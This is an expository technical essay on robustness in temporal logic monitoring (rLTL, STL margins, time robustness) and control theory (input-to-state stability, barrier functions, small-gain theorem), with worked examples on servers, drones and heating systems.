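A monitor checks a system as it runs, so it must evaluate an infinite trace from only its beginning. For an LTL formula, it can report "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown", and the first two verdicts are final. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues replace this verdict with four symbols, each 0, 1 or a question mark.

Their example is a drone that must always fly stably but has a shaky take-off in bad weather. An LTL monitor reports a violation in the first unstable second and gives no further information for the rest of the flight. The rLTL monitor starts at ????, changes to 0??? during the shaky take-off, and then to 0??1 once the drone has been stable for a moment. For some formulas, the verdict can become more precise up to four times.

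A formula is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Of the formulas that Mascle and colleagues reused from an influential earlier study, 44% are not monitorable in LTL, but all are monitorable in rLTL. In general, though, a formula can be monitorable in either logic without being monitorable in the other, and a definite digit may be of little use to an operator. In the drone's case, the final 1 means only that the drone has been stable at least once. The two middle digits depend on the infinite future and never settle, so the monitor can't report whether the drone has recovered for good. Mascle and colleagues proved that a monitor can never output 0011 or 0001, whatever the formula or the finite observation.

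### What counts as a small lapse in rLTL

On □b ("always b"), rLTL gives a score of 0111 to a server that fails for its first thirty years and then works perfectly forever, and 0011 to one that fails for a single second per century, forever. It ranks the first server higher, though nobody would prefer it, because it treats any finite number of failures as less than an infinite number. For the same reason, a proof that □b scores at least 0111 gives no deadline for recovery. It guarantees only that b holds from some point on, which is a liveness property, so no real run, being finite, can violate it.

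In *Omega-Regular Robustness*, Fisman and Sudit (2025) refine the five values into infinitely many. They give three scores to each trace made of a finite start followed by a loop that repeats forever. In order of importance, these measure whether the trace satisfies the property, how well the loop does, and how well the start does. To score a loop, they mark each step as helping, hurting or neutral, and roughly average the marks. One failure in every 2000 steps now ranks above one in every three, though both score 0011 in rLTL. Two initial failures also rank above a hundred. The automaton that computes these scores can be exponentially larger than the smallest one for the property itself. Because the loop still matters more than the start, the server with thirty bad years still ranks higher.

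Time limits are another way to add quantities. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) combines rLTL with Prompt-LTL, in which "eventually" can mean "within some fixed number of steps", and with linear dynamic logic, which can describe patterns that LTL can't. Any two of the three can be combined without exceeding the complexity of LTL.

The values also depend on how the engineer writes the formula. In LTL, □(a ∧ b) and □a ∧ □b mean the same thing. Suppose two sensors drop out alternately, so that a holds only at even steps and b only at odd steps. Then □a, □b and □a ∧ □b all have the value 0011, but □(a ∧ b) has the value 0000 because a ∧ b never holds.

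Rewriting an implication can do more harm. If an engineer replaces □a → □b with ¬□a ∨ □b, which is equivalent in LTL, a single overload gives □a the value 0111 and ¬□a the value 1111, so the whole formula is again vacuously 1111 whatever the server does. Tabuada and Neider stated that the first digit of an rLTL value always matches the LTL verdict. Mascle and colleagues point out that this is wrong for formulas with implications, as the last two rows of the trace table illustrate, and that replacing each implication with "not … or" makes it true. The same replacement brings any LTL formula into the class that is faster to check, so an engineer who uses it for speed may lose the robustness they chose rLTL for.

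Fisman and Sudit's scores don't depend on wording because they are computed from the set of traces that satisfy the property. But that set is the same for A → G and for ¬A ∨ G, and it includes the server that shuts down after one overload. Since every satisfying trace outranks every violating one, this server scores higher than one that was late once with no overload at all. I think any logic of this kind faces a dilemma, because scores that don't depend on wording can't distinguish an assumption from an alternative. An engineer could avoid this by scoring A and G separately and comparing the results.

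Long lists of assumptions, such as the vacuum-cleaning robot's list of doors that must keep opening, also remain a problem, because rLTL gives a list the value of its worst item. "p infinitely often" scores 1111 if p recurs forever, 0001 if it happens only finitely often, and 0000 if it never happens. If one door opens once and then jams, the list scores 0001 and the robot only has to visit each room once. If one door never opens, the list scores 0000, and the robot satisfies its specification at the top value without visiting any room.

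A single ranking may also not suit some lapses. Georgescu and colleagues, who weaken assumptions to fit violations that have already occurred, note that logical weakness gives only a partial order. For example, "at most one overload per hour" and "overloads only at night" are both weaker than "no overloads", but neither implies the other, and none of the five values corresponds to either. A second violation may fit one of them and break the other, so the engineer's choice between them matters.

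Finally, rLTL does not measure how large a lapse is. Its basic facts are either true or false at each step, so a second with 1001 requests and a second with 3000 count as the same lapse. Distinguishing them requires a logic that uses the measured numbers, such as signal temporal logic, which can measure by how much a formula is satisfied or violated.

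## What does a numerical margin of satisfaction guarantee?

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities such as speed, temperature or request rate. Its basic statements, called predicates, compare a quantity with a threshold, and its operators can have time limits, as in "always during the next three hours, the temperature is at most 24 °C". *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes STL as widely adopted in industry.

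Besides a yes-or-no verdict, STL gives each signal a margin, a number that measures how much the signal satisfies or violates a formula. If a server's limit is 1000 requests per second and the formula is "always at most 1000", a signal that peaks at 1001 has a margin of −1, and one that peaks at 3000 has a margin of −2000.

### Computing the margin

Engineers usually call the margin "robustness" and write it ρ. They compute it from the inside of the formula outwards:

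- **Predicate.** The margin is the distance to the threshold, with a minus sign if the predicate is false. For "the temperature is at most 24", it is 24 minus the temperature.
- **Not φ.** The margin is minus that of φ.
- **And, or.** "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- **Always, eventually.** "Always" takes the smallest margin over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

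Suppose a heating system must keep a room at or below 24 °C for three hours and bring it to at least 21 °C at some point in that time.

| Hour | Temperature (°C) | Margin of "at most 24" | Margin of "at least 21" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 7 | −4 |
| 1 | 19 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 23 | 1 | 2 |

"Always at most 24" has a margin of 1, the smallest number in its column. "Eventually at least 21" has a margin of 2, the largest in its column. The whole requirement joins them with "and", so its margin is the smaller of the two, 1.

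Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved what this margin guarantees for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. A signal with a positive margin satisfies the formula, and one with a negative margin violates it. If the margin is zero, the signal may do either. If the margin is r, every signal that stays less than |r| away from the measured one at every moment gets the same verdict. The thermometer in the example could be wrong by 0.9 degrees at every reading, in either direction, and the readings would still show correctly that the room met the requirement.

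The table has only one reading per hour, and the temperature could have peaked between readings. Fainekos and Pappas also worked out when a verdict on samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, between two samples the signal must not move further than the margin, and the samples must be frequent enough for the formula's time limits.

The computed margin can understate the true tolerance but never overstates it. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 and still meet the requirement. The computed margin is only 1, because 0 is 1 away from the nearest edge of each range. The computed margin is exact when a signal satisfies a formula that uses only "and" and "always" on its predicates.

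### Tolerating delay

A signal can have a large margin and still be very sensitive to timing. If the heating starts an hour late, the room reaches only 20.5 °C by hour 3 and misses the 21 °C target, even though that part of the requirement had a margin of 2.

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) therefore defines a second margin, time robustness. At a given moment, a predicate's time robustness is how long it has had its current truth value, with a minus sign if that value is false. The rules for "and", "always" and the other operators stay the same. If the result is s, delaying the signal's threshold crossings by less than |s| does not change the verdict. A mirror-image version measures how long the predicate will keep its current value, and covers events that happen too early.

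If the room warms steadily between hours 2 and 3, it reaches 21 °C after 2 hours and 12 minutes. By hour 3 it has been warm enough for 48 minutes, so it still meets the target with any delay shorter than that.

The room cannot tolerate a two-degree error and a 48-minute delay together. To have one degree to spare, it must reach 22 °C, which happens after 2 hours and 36 minutes and leaves only 24 minutes for delay. Donzé and Maler already described this trade-off. In *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, Schön and Lindemann (2026) compute all the pairs of tolerances in which neither can grow unless the other shrinks. They warn that treating the two separate margins as a joint tolerance is too optimistic. Their examples include a simulated F-16 flight around a no-fly zone, in which each position coordinate can be delayed by a different amount.

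Many systems record timestamped events instead of continuous signals. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) defines a time margin for such logs. Suppose a response must come between 10 and 20 seconds after a request. If the request comes at second 5, the response must come between seconds 15 and 25, so responses at seconds 16, 22 and 20 comply with margins of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. The verdict is certain to stay the same if the timestamp errors of all the events add up to less than the margin.

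Silvetti and colleagues tested this on a drone that had to enter three regions in order, each within a time window. They took three flights with margins of 5, 3 and 1, and made 1000 noisy copies of each by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the entry times. The share that still complied was 86%, 79% and 44%, respectively. They also made 20,000 noisy copies of the flight with margin 3. Every copy that violated the requirement had errors that added up to more than 3, but many copies with errors above that total still complied. So compliance is proven only when the total error is within the margin, though the requirement often holds for errors well above it.

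### From the signal to the environment

These theorems concern changes to the observed signal, whereas an assumption concerns the environment. An engineer can't tell from a one-degree margin indoors how wrong the assumed outdoor temperature can be before the requirement fails. If each degree of error outdoors changes the room temperature by at most 0.1 degrees, the requirement still holds for any error below 10 degrees. If each degree could change it by as much as 5 degrees, the requirement is guaranteed only for errors below 0.2 degrees.

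Fainekos and Pappas state the general condition. If every disturbed signal stays within δ of the undisturbed one, and the undisturbed signal's margin is greater than δ, then all the disturbed signals satisfy the formula too. The margin comes from STL, but δ has to come from analyzing the system, and control theory has methods for bounding it.

Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) combine the two parts in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*. They define a system's resilience as the largest ε for which the formula stays true under every disturbance of size at most ε. To compute it, they bound how far a disturbance of each size can push the system from its undisturbed path, then calculate the margin along the resulting curves for a sample of disturbance sizes. Since the margin can change only at a limited rate as the disturbance grows, a large enough margin at the sampled sizes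 ensures that the formula also holds at the sizes in between.

The result is a lower bound on resilience, so it is a threshold guarantee. In one example, an autonomous car must stay at least 3 metres from a fire truck at a crossing for 10 seconds. The calculation guarantees this for speed disturbances up to 2.0871 metres per second. In a simulation with a disturbance of 3 metres per second, the vehicles collided. For disturbances between those two values, there is no guarantee either way.

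In another example, five connected rooms must stay between 16 and 24 °C for six hours, and between 18 and 22 °C during the fourth hour. Das and colleagues find that the rooms tolerate outside fluctuations of ±0.4017 degrees, which seems very little for a building.

A tolerance can be small because the formula is demanding, the system is fragile or the calculation is loose. For one electric motor, Das and colleagues computed a tolerance of 0.2089 for staying in a safe region and 0.0187 for reaching a target region between seconds 15 and 20. For the same motor and the same safety formula, a cruder bound on how disturbances spread reduced the tolerance from 0.2089 to about 0.0000000002.

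The argument also looks weaker for "eventually" than for "always", which can be checked separately at each moment. Every curve might eventually reach the target, but a changing disturbance could keep moving the system between curves so that it never does. The motor reached its target in all 1000 simulated runs with random disturbances, but these are unlikely to include the worst possible disturbance.

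### Why a violated assumption raises the score

STL treats "A implies G" as "not A, or G". By the rules above, its margin is

ρ(A → G) = max(−ρ(A), ρ(G))

so the worse the assumption fails, the higher the score. For the server, let A be "always at most 1000 requests per second" and G "always an answer within 0.1 seconds".

| Peak load | Slowest answer (s) | ρ(A) | ρ(G) | ρ(A → G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
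| 990 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 990 | 0.2 | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1001 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 3000 | 60 | −2000 | −59.9 | 2000 |

The server that does everything right scores 0.02, and the one that takes a minute to answer scores 2000. This doesn't contradict any theorem. The peak load would have to fall by 2000 before the implication could become false, so 2000 is a correct tolerance, but it doesn't measure how well the server handles overload. In rLTL an engineer can avoid this problem by keeping the arrow, but in STL the arrow is only an abbreviation, so keeping it makes no difference.

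In *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues respond by having the engineer declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs. Their method then computes two numbers instead of one.

- **Output robustness** treats the input as fixed. A predicate about inputs alone counts as +∞ if true and −∞ if false, and the usual rules apply to the rest.
- **Input vacuity** gives every predicate that involves an output the value 0. If the result is positive, the input alone makes the formula true, whatever the system does.

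In the paper's main example, a request occurs when the request signal is at least 4, and the grant signal must reach 4 within 2 time units of each request. The request signal peaks at 5, and the grant signal never rises above 1. The standard margin is −1, because lowering the request signal by 1 would remove every request and make the formula true. Output robustness is −3, because the grant signal falls 3 short of the level needed to grant a request.

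Ferrère and colleagues also tested a model of a car engine. After the driver moves the accelerator pedal by more than 10 degrees, the ratio of air to fuel must stay within 1% of its target. In one run the pedal moved by only 9.95 degrees, so the requirement never applied. The standard margin was 0.08, which looks like an ordinary pass. Output robustness was infinite and input vacuity was 0.05, which together show that the pass was vacuous and that the pedal was 0.05 degrees short of triggering the requirement.

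Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a current monitoring library that supports the interface-aware variant.

Output robustness detects a vacuous pass but does not measure what the system did during it. After one overload, □a → □b scores +∞ whether the server answered one request late or shut down for good. An engineer can learn more from □(a → b), which means "in every second without overload, the server answers promptly". Each overloaded second then scores +∞, so the minimum over all seconds depends only on the others. A permanent shutdown now counts as a violation, but so does a single late answer in the second after the overload, while the server is still clearing its backlog.

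### Mixed units

The server's score of 2000 depends on counting single requests, and the same overload would score 2 if requests were counted in thousands. The standard margin compares numbers in different units as if they were on one scale, so changing a unit can change which signal dominates.

This can make falsification ineffective, a common way of testing in which a program varies a system's inputs and uses the margin to steer towards a violation. Ferrère and colleagues found a violation by running such a search on the engine model with the pedal angle in degrees. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, so that the 10-degree threshold became 0.028. All 100 attempts now scored 0.028 because the moments when the pedal stood still determined the score. The margin therefore could not guide the search. A search using output robustness found a violation after 88 attempts.

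In an industrial fuel-cell model, a yes-or-no input alone determined whether the standard margin was 0.5 or −0.5. Output robustness varied with how well the system responded, but neither search found a violation in this model.

### One moment decides the score

The "always" operator takes a minimum over time, so the margin depends only on the worst moment and not on how long a violation lasts. With a limit of 1000 requests per second, an hour at 1001 scores −1, far better than a single second at 3000, which scores −2000.

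Silvetti and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated hospital where robots deliver medical items. With ten robots, the median score for on-time delivery was −650, and the middle half of the scores ran from −5661 to 9. They explain that one badly delayed delivery can lower the score of a whole trajectory far below zero. A hospital manager could not tell from this score whether one delivery was late or all of them were.

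The minimum also causes problems for optimisation and machine learning, which adjust a system by following the gradient of a score. In the heating example, the overall margin depends only on the temperature at hour 3, so the gradient with respect to the temperature at any other hour is zero. The gradient changes abruptly when another hour becomes the worst. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025) adds that negation reverses the direction of improvement, and that implications have the same problem because they contain a negation.

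Researchers have tried replacing the minimum and maximum with smoother functions. *GradSTL* (2025), for example, computes a margin with adjustable smoothness and its derivative with respect to any variable of the signal. A common smooth substitute for the maximum of r₁, …, rₙ is

(1/k) · ln(e^(k·r₁) + … + e^(k·rₙ))

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. This can get the verdict wrong. If four readings are all half a degree below 21 °C, "eventually at least 21" has a margin of −0.5. With k = 1, the formula gives −0.5 + ln 4, or about +0.89, a pass for a room that never got warm enough. With k = 10 it gives −0.36, which has the right sign, but a large k also brings back the abrupt jumps.

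*Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) lists several ways around this. One is to use smooth functions that never exceed the true margin. A positive score then still proves satisfaction, but some signals that satisfy the formula get a negative score. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) offers a smoothed margin that is sound in this sense, and how it shares the gradient among moments does not depend on the length of the run.

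Averaging gives every moment some weight, as in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019). A plain average can be positive despite a violation. If the room had reached 25 °C at hour 3, the margins for "at most 24" would be 7, 5, 3.5 and −1, averaging about 3.6. The arithmetic-geometric mean avoids this by averaging only the failures if there are any, and using a form of geometric mean if there are none.

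Even when its sign is correct, an average margin does not show how large an error the verdict can survive. The original readings have an average margin of about 4.1 degrees, yet an error of 1.1 degrees at hour 3 is enough to break the limit. This is a serious loss for an engineer who wants to know that tolerance, but it may not matter for training a controller, since the engineer can check the finished controller with the standard margin. The standard margin also remains the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

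A margin defined as the minimum over a whole run is also limited by the worst moment so far. Once a vehicle has exceeded its speed limit by 5 km/h, its margin for the trip can never rise above −5, so a controller that maximises the margin gains nothing by avoiding speeds 4 km/h over the limit for the rest of the way. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) rejects the margin as a step-by-step reward for reinforcement learning because it depends on history, and uses it only to evaluate the results. Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues keep the margin as a robot's objective but compute it only over the path still ahead, using the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. This objective still favours keeping a distance after a near miss.

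## How does control theory tie the size of an error to the size of a disturbance?

Input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, is a standard way in control theory to bound how far a disturbance can push a system off its intended path. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes it as a commonly used notion of robust stability. The "input" is the disturbance, which can include model errors as well as wind or noise. The "state" x is the set of numbers that describe the system, measured so that x = 0 is where the engineer wants it to be.

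### The two terms of the bound

A system is input-to-state stable if, for every starting state x(0) and every disturbance d,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖)

where ‖d‖ is the largest size that the disturbance reaches. The first term bounds the effect of the starting state. It is larger for a worse start, and it shrinks to zero as time passes. The second term bounds the effect of the disturbance. The function γ is continuous, increasing and zero at zero, so a small disturbance can cause only a small lasting error. This is graceful degradation, with the violation measured by its peak.

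The simplest example is a system in which x decays at rate x and a disturbance adds to it:

dx/dt = −x + d

Solving the equation gives |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)·|x(0)| + ‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the size of the largest disturbance. If x starts at 10 and the disturbance never exceeds 0.5, then after 5 units of time the first term is 0.07 and x is at most 0.57. The first term shrinks toward zero, so the long-run bound on x is 0.5. No better bound is possible, because a constant disturbance of 0.5 holds x at 0.5.

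The same inequality shows that the error fades after a disturbance ends. An engineer can treat that moment as the new starting time, which makes the second term zero, and the accumulated error then fades like any other initial error.

Every stable linear system has a bound of this kind, with γ equal to a constant times ‖d‖, though the constant may be large. Sontag explains in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that input-to-state stability requires some γ to exist but doesn't limit how large it is. A system can therefore be input-to-state stable and still respond to a small disturbance with an unacceptably large error.

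### Diverging under a disturbance that fades

Nonlinear systems may have no such bound. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·d

Without a disturbance, x decays to zero from any starting value. But if x starts at √2 and the disturbance is d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), which fades to zero, the solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2), which grows without bound.

| Time | Disturbance | State |
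|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4999 | 0.01 | 100 |

The pull towards zero grows in proportion to x, while the effect of the disturbance grows with x², so the further out the system is, the smaller the disturbance needed to keep it moving outwards. At x = 10, the pull is 10, and a disturbance of 0.1 produces an outward push of 10.1. A constant disturbance of 1 drives x from 0 to infinity in about 2.4 units of time.

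So stability without a disturbance does not guarantee that a small disturbance causes only a small error. The proof that x returns to zero is correct for d = 0, but it gives no bound on x when d is small but nonzero.

Sontag points out that the example comes from an ordinary design method. The original system is dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the control. The obvious controller, u = −2x/(x² + 1), cancels the nonlinear part and leaves dx/dt = −x, but any error in applying u is multiplied by x² + 1. Subtracting a further x from the control adds −x − x³ to the right-hand side, and the cubic term outweighs the disturbance when x is large. With this change, disturbances of magnitude up to 1 leave x within about 0.57 of zero in the long run. The change requires much more control effort far from zero. At x = 10, the control has magnitude of about 10.2 instead of 0.2.

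Repairs like this are widely available. Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004), in *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, showed how to design feedback that makes a system input-to-state stable against errors in its actuators, the parts that carry out commands. Their result applies when the control enters linearly and some control can steer the state to the target from any start. Sontag (2002), in *A Remark on the Converging-Input Converging-State Property*, also proved that the state of a system like the one above still returns to zero under a fading disturbance, provided the state stays bounded rather than running off to infinity.

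Some systems tolerate disturbances only up to a limit. In dx/dt = −arctan x + d, another of Sontag's examples, the pull towards zero never reaches π/2, or about 1.57. If the disturbance stays within 1, x eventually stays within tan 1, or about 1.56, of zero. If the disturbance stays within 1.5, that bound grows to 14.1. A constant disturbance of π/2 drives x to infinity, so the system is not input-to-state stable. It has a weaker property, integral ISS, which bounds the state by the disturbance accumulated over time instead of its peak, so even a very strong disturbance can have only a limited effect if it is brief enough.

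### Letting the safe set grow

Often an engineer only needs the state to stay within a safe set, such as the positions at least a metre from a wall, rather than reach a particular point. A common tool for this is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The controller ensures dh/dt ≥ −λh for some constant λ > 0. As h approaches zero, the fastest it may fall also approaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

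A disturbance can make h fall faster than the controller allows. The usual remedy is to add a buffer, but Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, noted that engineers had no way to estimate how large it should be. They defined a safe set as input-to-state safe if the system always stays in the slightly larger set

h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0

If a disturbance can push dh/dt at most ι(‖d‖) below −λh, then γ(‖d‖) = ι(‖d‖)/λ. At the edge of the larger set, the controller's push towards safety balances the worst disturbance.

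Kolathaya and Ames give the example of the system dx/dt = −x + x²(u + d), which must keep x at or below 2, so h = 2 − x. Without a disturbance, x stays safe with no control (u = 0). If there is still no control, a constant disturbance of 1 sends x from 2 to infinity in about 0.7 units of time. With the controller u = −x², they prove that x stays below 2 + ‖d‖²/4, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. This bound is conservative. At x = 2, x changes at a rate of 4d − 18 under this controller, so no disturbance below 4.5 can push it past 2.

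Dividing the control by a number ε, so that u = −x²/ε, changes the bound to 2 + ε‖d‖²/4. With ε = 0.1 and a disturbance of 1, x stays below 2.025, but the controller pushes ten times as hard, even when x is far from the edge. The tunable version in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes ε depend on h. The controller can then react strongly near the edge and gently deep inside the safe set, which makes it less conservative. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) varies ε in a simulation of a pendulum whose angle must stay between −1 and 1. The pendulum stayed in the safe set with smaller values of ε, but with larger values the disturbance pushed it out, though only by a bounded amount.

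Whether a bounded breach of a safety limit is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the limit. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, distinguish an unsafe situation, such as driving too close to another car, from a catastrophe, such as hitting it. In their example, an object should stay 2 metres from a wall, and a standard barrier controller sets its acceleration. With the gains they chose, an object that enters the 2-metre zone at more than about 11.8 metres per second would hit the wall because the controller commands too little braking, even though the example puts no limit on braking. Moon and colleagues add a term that acts like a stiffening spring and grows without limit near the wall, so an object can enter the zone but not cross it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, use a similar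 growing resistance at the edge of the safe set itself. Their proof requires the disturbance to be bounded, but the designer doesn't have to know the bound. Real brakes have a maximum force, so neither design can stop an object that arrives too fast.

### How wrong can the model be?

Engineers also need to know how wrong a model can be before feedback makes things worse. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the real system's response to commands can differ from the model's before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate. A lag of 60° is a sixth of a second at one cycle per second and a sixtieth of a second at ten.

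Suppose a system follows dx/dt = x + m·u, where u is the control input and m is the actuator's strength, which the model takes to be 1. The controller u = −2x gives dx/dt = (1 − 2m)x, so x decays if m is above ½ and grows if m is below it. The proof of stability is therefore a threshold guarantee, which holds only if the actuator has more than half its modelled strength. Performance can still get worse above the threshold. At m = 0.51, x decays fifty times more slowly than at m = 1.

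The linear-quadratic regulator is a controller that minimises a weighted total of squared errors and squared control effort. If it can measure the whole state, it stays stable for every m above ½ and has a phase margin of at least 60°, whatever weights the engineer chooses. Most controllers can't measure the whole state, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and is optimal for the noise in the model. The combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator.

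Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether the combination has any guaranteed margins. The whole abstract reads "There are none." Doyle's proof is a system with two state variables, of which the controller measures only one. Let q be the weight on errors and σ the assumed strength of the noise that drives the system. The loop is unstable if m exceeds

1 + 1/(f·g), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and g = 2 + √(4 + σ)

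| q and σ | Upper limit on m |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.0625 |
| 1 | 1.056 |
| 100 | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 1.0001 |

No choice of weights lets the loop tolerate an actuator 6.25% stronger than modelled, and with large weights an error of 0.01% makes it unstable. The filter predicts the unmeasured variable from the model, so if the actuator is stronger than modelled, the controller acts on a wrong estimate. Doyle notes that engineers had often treated a lower penalty on control effort and more assumed noise as ways to make a design less sensitive to errors, but these changes shrink the margin.

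The proof shows that no margin is guaranteed for all LQG regulators, but a particular regulator may have good margins. Doyle concluded that designers must test each design, and suggested that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter could improve the design. Making a controller robust to one kind of error can also worsen its performance elsewhere, because a conservation law on feedback limits how much it can suppress disturbances at all frequencies at once.

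### When errors go round a loop

The small-gain theorem covers a more general kind of model error, in which the model leaves out part of the system. The modelled and missing parts affect each other in a feedback loop. Each part has a gain, which is the most it can multiply the size of a signal by. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, the loop is stable.

For example, suppose the modelled part has a gain of 4 and a disturbance adds up to 1 to its error e. If the missing part has gain g, then |e| ≤ 4g·|e| + 1, which gives

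|e| ≤ 1/(1 − 4g)

An error of 1 can grow to 5 when g = 0.2 and to 25 when g = 0.24. The theorem gives a bound only when g is below 0.25, and that bound rises steeply as g approaches the threshold. The theorem is also conservative, because it assumes that the two parts always reinforce each other. If they partly cancel, the loop can be stable with larger gains.

Jiang, Praly and Teel proved a version of the small-gain theorem for input-to-state stable systems, in which the gains can be nonlinear functions. Grüne (2002) derived a quantitative version and numerical stability margins for nonlinear systems. Engineers can use such theorems to combine components without analysing the whole system from scratch. A chain without a loop is simpler, because input-to-state stable systems connected in series are always input-to-state stable.

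### Software that must recover

These bounds don't apply directly to software, because a program's states have no natural distances between them. A single wrong input may move a program into any state. *A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) found that standard synthesis methods can produce strategies that let a bounded disturbance force the system into an arbitrary state.

Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh (2011), in *Input/Output Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets*, defined gains for systems whose inputs and outputs take finitely many values, and gave conditions under which feedback loops of such systems are stable. Tabuada, Balkan and colleagues (2012), in *Input-output robustness for discrete systems*, adapted input-to-state stability itself. The designer supplies two costs, one for how far the environment departs from its assumed behaviour and one for how far the system departs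 from its intended behaviour. Rungger and Tabuada write the resulting condition for systems with both software and physical parts as

O(t) ≤ max over t′ ≤ t of μ(γ(I(t′)), t − t′)

Here I(t′) is the size of the disturbance at step t′, and O(t) is the size of the error in the system's behaviour at step t. γ converts the size of a disturbance into the size of its immediate effect, and μ makes that effect fade over time.

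Suppose γ doubles the disturbance and μ halves the effect at every step. A single disturbance of size 4 then allows a deviation of at most 8 immediately, followed by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. If deviations are measured in whole numbers, a deviation of at most 0.5 must be 0, so the system returns to its intended behaviour after four steps. Tabuada's *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems* requires that the effect of a one-step disturbance on software disappear in finitely many steps, and this example meets that requirement. If the disturbance of size 4 never stops, the deviation can stay at 8 but can't exceed it.

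Some systems don't recover like this. *Lipschitz Robustness of Timed I/O Systems* (2015) compares two small circuits, each with a one-second memory. In one, a brief input error reappears in the output forever, while in the other its effect ends within a bounded time.

When finite-state automata describe the system and its costs, a computer can, in polynomial time, both check this kind of robustness and synthesise a controller that enforces it. The designer still has to choose sensible costs. Rungger and Tabuada acknowledge that they don't know how to express liveness requirements this way, since it is unclear what cost to assign to a request that is still waiting for an answer.

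### Tests with more disturbance than the model allowed

In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), a quadcopter whose original safety analysis assumed no wind had to fly through a narrow passage where a fan produced a strong wind. When the drone relied on that analysis, the wind consistently pushed it into an obstacle. When the controller received wind data from a simulated flow sensor and updated its safety analysis in flight, the drone got through in 9 of 10 trials. The researchers suspect that uneven airflow caused the one failure.

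A drone without a flow sensor can infer the disturbance from its own motion. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares the last three time steps with 250,000 candidate forces and can use the one that fits best. It kept a quadrotor safe while a load swinging beneath it exerted a constantly changing force. In the wind tests, the candidates covered forces of up to 0.2 newtons along each axis. A stronger gust would fall outside that range, so the drone still depends on an assumption about the wind, but a much weaker one than assuming there is none.

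Disturbance estimates also have errors. *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) tested two barrier controllers that estimated disturbances on a robot carrying different payloads. When the estimates were treated as exact, the controllers exceeded the safety limit by 0.366 and 0.597 millimetres. When a bound on the estimation error was added, both stayed within the limit. The small violations fit the pattern of input-to-state safety, in which a small unmodelled error causes a small violation.

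*Neural Barriers* (2026) derives such a bound from recent flight data for a 38-gram quadrotor in fan wind of 7.62 metres per second. A neural network predicts the forces missing from the model, and conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses roughly the last second of prediction errors to bound the next one. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the next errors resembling the recent ones, which is least likely at the start of a gust.

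Learned controllers can fail even under disturbances that their designers planned for. *MADR* (2025) compared two of them over 100,000 simulated quadrotor flights past a pillar, under worst-case disturbances. One was safe in 98.9% of flights and the other in 86.6%. These results don't prove that either controller is safe, and an adversary would look for the cases in which it fails.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) proves a limit on how much a neural controller can amplify a disturbance. For an inverted pendulum, the proof covered a region of states 78.1 times as large as with an older method. Most of the gain came from better checking, which made the region 51.2 times as large before any training.

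*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies barrier control to a language model, treating text generation as a changing state whose safety score must stay above a floor. If disturbances can lower the score's rate of change by at most a known amount, the controller can compensate by tightening its constraint by the same amount. Without tightening, the proof guarantees the floor only for disturbances within an explicit limit. The proof also covers only disturbances that act through the same channel as the controller's corrections, so it excludes even small disturbances that change the safety score directly.

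## How are controllers built that make few errors when the environment makes few?

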